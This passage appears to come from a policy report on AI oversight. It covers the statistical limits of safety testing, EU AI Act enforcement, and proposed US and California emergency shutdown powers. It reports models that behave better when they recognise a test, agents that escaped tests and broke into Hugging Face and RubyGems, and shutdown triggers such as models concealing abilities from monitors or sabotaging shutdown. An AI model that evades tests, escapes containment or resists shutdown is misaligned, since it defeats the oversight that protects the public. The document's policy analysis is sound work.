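A model that fails 1 per cent of the time would therefore pass such a test only about once in 20 attempts. Passing the test thus puts an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. For *n* clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

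The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the test can't rule out a rate just under 1 per cent. At that rate, a model would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses, and large developers' models handle a million requests very quickly. That many rude replies from a chatbot might be acceptable, but even one break-in to another company's servers by an agent may be too many.

To bring the bound down to one in a million, the evaluator would need about 3 million clean runs. That many runs is feasible for short questions that a computer can mark, but not for a task like Astra's attack on a browser, which took 41 hours.

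The two conditions on the runs are also hard to meet. A model that handles one version of a prompt well will probably handle the others well too, so 300 versions of one prompt don't count as 300 independent trials. The tasks must also resemble those the model will be given in use. A hostile user keeps trying requests until one works rather than choosing them at random, so a low average failure rate is a poor measure of what a determined attacker can do.

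### When a model behaves differently under test

The bound is invalid if the model can recognise a test and behaves better during it, because the 300 runs then don't measure its failure rate in real use.

Suppose a model recognises half of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 150 runs are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves, so the bound on its failure rate in real use rises to about 2 per cent, or 20,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognises nine runs in ten, only 30 are informative and the bound is nearly 10 per cent. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound. The evaluator would see the same clean result in each case and wouldn't know which applied.

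This is a practical problem with Astra, which mentioned being tested in roughly half of Apollo Research's samples. A mention does not prove that Astra would have behaved worse if it had not suspected a test, but a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, as ExploitGym apparently did for the research model behind most of the July breach. Whether a test overstates or understates the danger, its result reflects the test conditions, and an evaluator has to show that real use is similar.

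Evaluators could get around this by relying less on staged tests and more on records of the model's actual work. If a developer's logs covered a million real tasks without a serious failure, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about three in a million, assuming that monitoring would have caught every failure. If it caught only half of them, the bound would double. An evaluator can estimate the share caught by planting fake violations and counting how many the monitors catch.

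This kind of work requires access to logs and staff, and permission to interfere with the monitoring. Illinois' auditors will be entitled to much less. The November plan might not allow it either, since UA.News describes the plan as giving evaluators "sufficient access to the models", although Wiblin understands it to include full access to people and information. The legislature will have to make the wording precise, because a company under pressure will interpret "sufficient" in its own way.

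### The shortage of evaluators

The business groups that opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but supporters of regulation broadly agree. Wiblin says there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every AI company in depth, and Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its supply of them.

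In the summer of 2026, the companies relied on only a few outside evaluators. Irregular, for example, tested models for both Meta and OpenAI. Under SB 813, the state must consider "lapses in cybersecurity" when deciding whether to suspend an IVO. But if there were only three competent evaluators and California suspended one, the other two might not be able to take over its work, and officials would be reluctant to leave a developer without an evaluator. The November plan and Hadfield's theory both rely on the threat to revoke a licence, which will be weak until there are more licence holders.

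Compulsory audits would help, because a guaranteed market attracts investors and staff, but they could also attract firms without the right expertise. Large accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, so Illinois' audit may suit them well. Very few have people who can tell whether a model is hiding what it can do. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reported that the November plan aims to make evaluators' risk assessments accurate and not "just regulatory theater". California will probably get such theatre if the requirement comes into force before the experts exist.

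### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest developers in the field, have offered to accept outside evaluators without waiting for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to having outside evaluators embedded in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, according to ANI, an Indian news agency. Wiblin says both men want every frontier developer to accept such evaluators and give them very broad access.

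An embedded evaluator works at the company day to day, so they don't have to reconstruct events from documents months later. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI in May could have read the agents' notes to each other and asked why nobody had stopped the tests. Embedding also avoids part of the testing problem, because the evaluator can watch models doing real work.

The arrangement makes evaluators less independent. Those who share an office with the staff they check, and need their help every day, feel more of the soft pressure that Saurous described. Bank supervisors who work inside large banks face the same risk, and regulators sometimes rotate them for that reason. Embedding also keeps scarce experts at the companies that volunteered, while developers that made no pledge go unexamined.

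Without a law, the developer decides which outside evaluators to admit, what they may see and when they must leave. It could make its pledge more binding by writing it into its safety framework. SB 53 would then require the developer to keep its evaluators until it published a different framework and explained the change, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor would have to check that the evaluators were there.

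## The EU AI Act: a regulator with powers to inspect, restrict and fine

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American state laws because it lets a regulator examine a model for itself. The regulator is the European Commission, the EU's executive body, acting through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, test its model, require changes, take the model off the European market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

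Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as recruitment or medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and applies to any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

### Which models the rules cover

The strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The legal definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The impact may come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage, so it is much broader than the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53.

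The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York, and the Act has no revenue test. By the usual estimate, a model with 100 billion active parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the day the model reached the threshold.

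The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. This power is useful because, as training becomes more efficient, highly capable models can fall below the threshold. California would need a new act to change its definition. The Commission's power still depends on somebody noticing the model, since a developer below the threshold has no duty to report it.

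### What a developer has to do

Developers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, its developer has four more duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
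- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack.

The AI Act differs from SB 53 mainly in its duty to reduce risk. A developer that accurately disclosed weak safeguards could still breach the Act. Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

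But the Act does not specify how much risk is too much, or how a developer should test for it. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of this detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk.

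### The Safety and Security chapter

A company that signs this chapter agrees to write a safety framework and to give the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time it releases the model. It must consider at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, the company states in advance the level of risk it would accept. It may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

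Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too. A company can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, which could well happen while there are so few. The company also names the attackers its security measures should stop, which must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state.

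The chapter is most specific about incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that its ninth commitment requires companies to set up a process for tracking and reporting incidents throughout the model's life. The Code gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have to report it within five days. Under SB 53, the same theft becomes reportable only after someone is hurt.

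The Code shares SB 53's central weakness, since the developer still decides which risks are acceptable. But the AI Office can challenge that decision, and no California official has a comparable power.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it.

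Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it has met them, while Meta has to persuade the Commission that some other method is adequate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, by Christoph (2026), notes that under the Commission's guidelines, signatories get more trust, and other companies should expect more requests for information and more detailed questions. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. It promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, but only for the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026.

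### From a question to a ban

The Commission usually begins by requesting documents under Article 91 of the Act. It can ask for the paperwork a developer must keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance.

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the office to first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and allows it to appoint independent experts. The office can demand access to the model through the interface that software developers use or by other technical means, including the source code, whereas Illinois' auditors have no clear right to such access.

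The European Commission can also request measures from a developer, who may be fined for failing to comply. *Article 93* allows the Commission to require new safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where that is "necessary and appropriate". If a developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

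A withdrawal stops sales in the EU, but it does not oblige the developer to switch the model off elsewhere. (Emergency shutdown orders are the subject of the next section.)

*Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, ignores a required measure, or refuses access for an evaluation. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response before deciding. The company can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

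### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered model security, independent outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

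The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after their models broke into other organisations during tests. The office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Commission officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission about their July announcements before making them. California's emergency office had no legal right to such a report.

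OpenAI did not formally report another incident, in May, in which its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in touch with OpenAI but had received no incident report. Euractiv says the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an event must be before the duty to report applies.

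The difficulty comes from the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A break-in that does little damage does not clearly fit any of these. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. For companies that signed the Code, its category of cybersecurity breaches fills part of this gap.

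The AI Office has also had trouble getting access to a model. It took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an October AFP report carried by The New Indian Express. A right of access in EU law is much less useful if the developer's own government blocks access.

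By early December, the public record showed requests for information, but no fine and no order to withdraw a model. The Commission told AFP that the rules were working because companies had handed over information. It declined to give details, so outsiders cannot check whether the claim is true.

Around 125 people worked at the AI Office in October. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and that the Commission reserved the right to interview company staff during investigations. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that the office had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and appointed Alessandro Abate of Oxford University as lead scientific adviser.

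The office's staff of 125 is still small for the job. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for general-purpose models alone, and the office's staff also have other work. A 2026 amendment to the Act added to that work by making the office the only supervisor of AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wants the office to have more technical staff, more money and more independence.

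### How much the fines deter

For a hypothetical developer with $60 billion of annual revenue, the European maximum fine of 3 per cent would be $1.8 billion. The table compares that with the American penalties described in earlier sections and shows how long the developer would take to earn each sum.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.8 billion | 11 days |
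| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 9 minutes, then 26 minutes |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 9 minutes |
| California's general consumer law | $2,500 per violation | Just over a second |

California would have to prove 1,800 separate violations of SB 53 to reach the European figure.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would instead fine a developer for each day it fails to comply. A hypothetical fine of $1 million a day would take almost five years to reach $1.8 billion, and one of $20 million a day would take 90 days. Daily fines suit a continuing violation, such as refusing to shut a model down, but do little about one that ends before anybody discovers it, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

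A fine deters a company only if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from breaking the rules. Suppose the developer could gain $150 million by skipping a month of safety tests. A fine of $1.8 billion would outweigh that gain if the chance of paying it were above 1 in 12 (150 ÷ 1,800). Under SB 53, a single fine of $1 million would leave the developer $149 million ahead even if it were certain to pay.

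The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum fine on a first offence, because Article 101 requires it to weigh the gravity and duration of the breach and to act proportionately. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, or $180 million, the chance of paying it would have to exceed 83 per cent for the fine to deter a breach. An understaffed office can't be expected to fine offenders that reliably, so the fines may deter less than their size suggests.

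Withdrawal could be the bigger threat. If the developer earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, losing that market for three months would cost it $3 billion. Withdrawal would also disrupt European customers who had done nothing wrong, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate.

For companies with a turnover below 500 million euros, the maximum fine is 15 million euros, because that is more than 3 per cent of their turnover. A well-funded new company with low sales could therefore face a substantial penalty in Europe, even though SB 53's main fines would not apply to it.

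The Commission has penalised large American companies under other laws. In July 2026 it announced an 890 million euro fine for Google under the EU's competition rules for digital markets. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. A fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would probably bring the same reaction.

### Slow procedure and borrowed evidence

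Critics doubt that the Commission can keep up with the companies it supervises. The best precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Christoph, the Act's duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, and AI can change a lot in that time.

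Christoph thinks the early cases mattered anyway, because platforms began to take the law seriously once the Commission started asking questions. The AI Act also avoids one known cause of delay, because the Commission fines AI developers directly. The EU's data protection law relies on national authorities, some of which have been slow or short of staff. Binding commitments can settle a dispute faster than litigation, as long as they are specific enough to check.

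A related complaint is that the AI Office relies on developers' own tests. The Act makes developers responsible for evaluation, and the office mostly reads the results. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, calls information requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

The Commission can point to Article 92, which exists for this purpose, but the delay over Mythos shows how much can go wrong in practice. Because models can recognise when they are being tested, the office should also ask for logs of their real use. Article 91 appears to allow this where the logs are necessary to assess compliance.

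### The burden on European firms

The EU has partly accepted that the Act is hard to comply with. The European Commission said that consultations in 2025 had revealed problems in carrying it out. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* to simplify it. The amended Act delays most rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and some until August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

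Few European companies train models large enough for the systemic-risk rules, so those rules apply mostly to American and Chinese developers. A firm that adapts somebody else's model takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original, and even then it has to document only its changes. Small firms may also benefit, because the developer has to tell them what its model can and cannot do.

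The objection is stronger for a European company trying to catch up. Once it trains a model with 10^25 operations, it has the same four duties as OpenAI and far less money to spend on them. The flat maximum fine of 15 million euros would be 30 per cent of turnover for a company with a turnover of 50 million. The requirement that fines be proportionate should keep an actual fine below that, but the cost of evaluations and security doesn't fall in line with a company's size. The Commission could help by accepting a developer's argument that its model is well behind the most advanced ones.

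Some smaller European companies want more action from the EU. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, complained after the Hugging Face breach that "Europe's response to it has been silence".

### Models in testing and models nobody sells

The Act may not apply to a model that is not on the market. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, both Article 2(8) and the definition of a general-purpose model exclude AI models that a company uses for research and development before placing them on the market. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament conclude that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase".

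The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU's market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation, which he says normally begins to apply when a company puts a product on sale.

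The Commission can reasonably argue that the Act covers a model before it is released to customers, because Article 55 refers to risks from development. The argument is weaker for a model that the company never sells. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that some purely internal uses don't count as placing a model on the market, but that this exception doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. That would help the Commission if a company used such a model in a system it ran in Europe, but much less if the model stayed on computers in the United States and served only the developer's own researchers.

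The Hugging Face attack involved both kinds of model, and most of the agents ran on the one OpenAI never meant to release. Only the Court of Justice can settle whether the Act applied to that model, and a case could take years.

Other EU laws on cybersecurity and data protection may apply to a break-in whatever the model's status. Liability is less certain, because the EU shelved a proposed law that would have made it easier to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Gori notes that under the EU's general rules on defective products, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. A court would then have to ask what the AI developer had done to prevent the model's escape.

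Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also warns that if the Commission restricts a model after an incident, the developer can say it has retired that model and moved to another. He suggests requirements for the testing itself, such as keeping models off the internet until the company has fixed the problem.

Even without a clear legal right, the Commission has some influence over internal models, because a developer that wants to sell its next product in Europe has a reason to cooperate.

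## The AI Kill Switch Act and California's plan for emergency shutdown

As of early December 2026, no American law had been written to let officials stop a dangerous AI model in an emergency. Two proposals would create that power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a developer to restrict or shut down a model. California's November 2026 recommendations would give the state a similar power.

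Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before that announcement. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January.

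### Which companies H.R. 9917 covers

The bill covers systems developed with compute that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or a similar connection, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

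The cost test gets weaker as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second rents for $2 an hour. Then $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, somewhat below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. If the rental price halves, the same money buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and the bill would no longer cover a model that took 10^26 operations. However, the compute used to "develop" a system may include earlier experiments as well as the final training run.

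Read strictly, the revenue test would exclude most new models, because it counts revenue "from such technology" in the previous year and a new model has none. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September 2026. Unless it earned $500 million in its first four months, the bill would not cover it until 2028, after a full calendar year of sales. A court might instead read "technology" to mean the company's AI products in general. DHS could also fix the wording, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

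### What a developer would have to be able to do

A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to:

- stop the model from processing requests
- cut off users' access
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or DHS identifies as a risk
- shut the model down.

DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures that match the severity and urgency of the danger. The company might slow the model's answers, reduce its compute, disable one function, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. DHS would have to consider the risk of any of these measures disrupting critical infrastructure.

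As Anadolu Agency explains, the bill gives DHS no direct access to a developer's servers, so the company would carry out any order itself. The bill does not require companies to test their ability to do so before an emergency.

### When DHS could give an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could give an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent. Four kinds of event count:

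- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- the model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- the model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

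The last of these is the bill's definition of loss of control. Its examples include an AI system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission and getting unauthorised access to its own weights. The definition has no threshold for harm, so a shopping assistant that started collecting discount codes without being asked could meet it. The only protection against a drastic response would be the rule that an order must be proportionate.

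The bill is also too narrow because it allows an order only after an incident, and an emergency power ought to cover imminent danger too. Congressman Ted Lieu's release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a power to stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". But if testers showed that a model on sale would help anyone make a biological weapon, DHS could not act until somebody had used it or the model had misbehaved in another way the bill covers.

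Concealment is also a difficult trigger. FindLaw, a legal information site, asks how anyone will know if models become very good at hiding what they can do. The company's monitors would have to detect the concealment, and the company would then have 15 days to report it.

After an order, the company must act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users when possible, and confirm that it has complied. DHS verifies compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

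After giving notice and a chance for a hearing, DHS could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it violated the law, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A developer with annual revenue of $60 billion takes in $20 million in about three hours. Paying the fine would be cheaper than switching off a model that made more than $20 million a day in profit. A company with annual revenue of $500 million would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days of the same fine. The secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a large company would probably fear a court order more than the fine.

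### California's containment protocol and emergency order

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to be able to shut down a large model before they began training it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, but after the summer's breaches he asked state agencies how to require a kill switch, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

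Under the November plan, a developer would write a Risk Containment Protocol for shutting down its models, and somebody would have to verify that the protocol worked. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut them down. This improves on H.R. 9917, because a drill can reveal problems before an emergency, such as a forgotten copy of the model on a research computer or a cloud partner with nobody on duty at night.

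State officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. CalMatters describes the power as a backstop for cases in which a company refuses to contain its own system. UA.News reports that the order would take effect immediately and that the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. If disabling a model's internet access would stop an attack, for example, they could not shut down the whole model. H.R. 9917 calls for a proportionate order but doesn't specify when one must end.

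The plan does not specify which official would order a shutdown. The governor answers to voters but might want the publicity. The Attorney General may be suing the same company, as Rob Bonta is now suing OpenAI. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and is used to acting quickly, but it would also investigate each order afterwards, so it would be reviewing its own decisions. It could be workable for the office to give the order and for someone else to investigate it.

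Governor-elect Becerra has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### A shutdown that has already happened

The federal government has shown that an agency can act fast, but also that an order can end up affecting more users than it covers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic cut off all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions, The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported.

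The order followed a report that users could jailbreak Fable 5, which had been on sale for only days. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Anthropic called the response "disproportionate" and warned that the same approach could halt every developer's new models. The company said the weaknesses were minor and other models shared them. Outsiders could not check who was right, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

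Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* traces the order's likely legal basis to a 2018 export law. The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but had never used one so broadly.

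The June order shows a problem with the rule of least restrictive means. Its terms were narrower than a shutdown because they allowed American customers to keep using the models, but in practice it shut the models down for everybody. A targeted order works only if the developer can already separate one group of users or one function from the rest, so the graduated abilities in H.R. 9917 are worth having even if DHS never gives an order.

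### Order first or court first

Anthropic has since proposed a different procedure in a draft federal bill, which it confirmed in October it was circulating in Congress. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop a model, and no other agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The danger used to justify a halt would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

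| | California's plan | H.R. 9917 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A state official, not yet chosen | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Grounds | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of loss of human control | An incident that has already occurred | Imminent danger of more than $1 billion of damage, or of more than 50 people killed or severely injured |
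| Court's role | Review after the order takes effect | Review after the order takes effect | Approval before any order |

California's route is probably the fastest, since one official could act on a warning alone. H.R. 9917 requires a consultation, which might take an hour or several days, and can be used only after an incident. Anthropic's draft gives the best protection against a mistaken or malicious order, but Commerce would need to prepare a case while the danger continued.

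Suppose, using invented figures, that a real emergency costs $1 billion for each day the model keeps running, and that a needless shutdown costs customers and the developer $50 million a day. Suppose also that a judge takes two days to decide and is always right. If the judge has to decide before the shutdown, each real emergency costs an extra $2 billion and false alarms cost nothing. If the shutdown comes first and the judge reviews it within two days, real emergencies cost nothing extra and each false alarm costs $100 million. Shutting down first is then cheaper on average if more than about 1 alarm in 21 is real.

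If a mistaken order lasted 19 days, as long as Anthropic's customers were without the two models in June, each false alarm would cost $950 million, and acting before the review would be cheaper only if about a third or more of alarms were real. The speed of the review therefore matters as much as whether it comes before or after the order. H.R. 9917 sets no deadline for the court and gives the secretary up to five days to reconsider the secretary's own decision. Both H.R. 9917 and the California plan would be better if they required a judge to make a first ruling within two or three days.

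The calculation assumes honest officials, and Anthropic's route offers more protection if they are not. An official who can switch off a company's main product has a lot of influence over the company, even without using that power. Requiring a judge's approval in advance would make a threat to use it less credible. In February, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use the Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A federal judge suspended the label and found the government's measures likely unlawful, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

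Anthropic has an interest in making its own models hard to stop, but its experience in June is still evidence for a judicial check. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival House bill. The process in the draft could be made faster without giving up its main protection. Federal judges already issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side, and Congress could keep a judge on call for these cases.

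### H.R. 9917 and the July breach

Lieu and Moran used the Hugging Face breach to argue for their bill, but the bill might not have applied to it. The bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skill, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion covered everything they did.

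The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so DHS could reasonably have replied that agents running commands on another company's servers were no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a court could read that phrase more broadly.

The second difficulty is that the bill covers companies that offer a system to third parties, and OpenAI did not offer anyone the research model behind most of the attack. DHS might have been able to restrict only GPT-5.6 Sol, the less important of the two models.

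There is good reason to exclude tests, because testers provoke models into misbehaving so that developers can correct the behavior, and a company that risked a shutdown order each time would have a reason to test less. The sponsors could protect testing and still cover the breach if they excluded only conduct that stays inside the test environment and extended the bill to models that a company runs for itself.

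Even a perfectly drafted shutdown power would have done little in July. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only a week after it had ended, so there was nobody to send an order to during the attack. Once OpenAI knew, it moved to contain the agents without being ordered to, whereas California's power is meant for companies that refuse to act. Anthropic's draft would have required a danger of more than $1 billion of damage or 50 serious casualties, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading companies had caused harm on that scale.

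### What an order cannot reach

A shutdown order reaches only the copies that the developer controls, so it would cut off honest customers but leave a stolen copy running. H.R. 9917 also requires a company to preserve the model's weights after a shutdown. Investigators need the weights to find out what happened, but keeping them means somebody could still steal the model or restart it.

The same limit applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. An order could make large hosting companies take a model down, which would reduce its use, but it would not affect copies on private machines or in other countries. H.R. 9917 would cover few of these developers, because it applies only to companies that run a service and earn $500 million from it. When DHS updates the definitions, it must consider how a company makes its weights available. But a wider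 definition would not remove copies already downloaded, so a government can usefully intervene only before the weights are published.

Large developers often sell one model through several cloud companies as well as through their own service. A full shutdown has to cover all of these services, but the developer may not directly control copies on a partner's computers. The developer would need contracts that require each partner to act at any hour. Some cloud companies might meet the bill's criteria themselves, and then DHS could send orders to them directly.

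Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. If it has planted malicious code on other people's machines or passed on stolen passwords, the code keeps running and the passwords still work. The victims have to respond as they would to any other cyberattack.

A shutdown also harms the people who rely on the model. The June shutdown frustrated customers across the technology industry and cut short security specialists' early experiments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Fable 5 was only days old at the time. Stopping a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would do far more damage, and officials who knew this might hesitate too long. The best remedy in H.R. 9917 is moving customers to an earlier version, provided that version doesn't have the same fault and customers have tested the change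 before they need it.

### Thierer's objections

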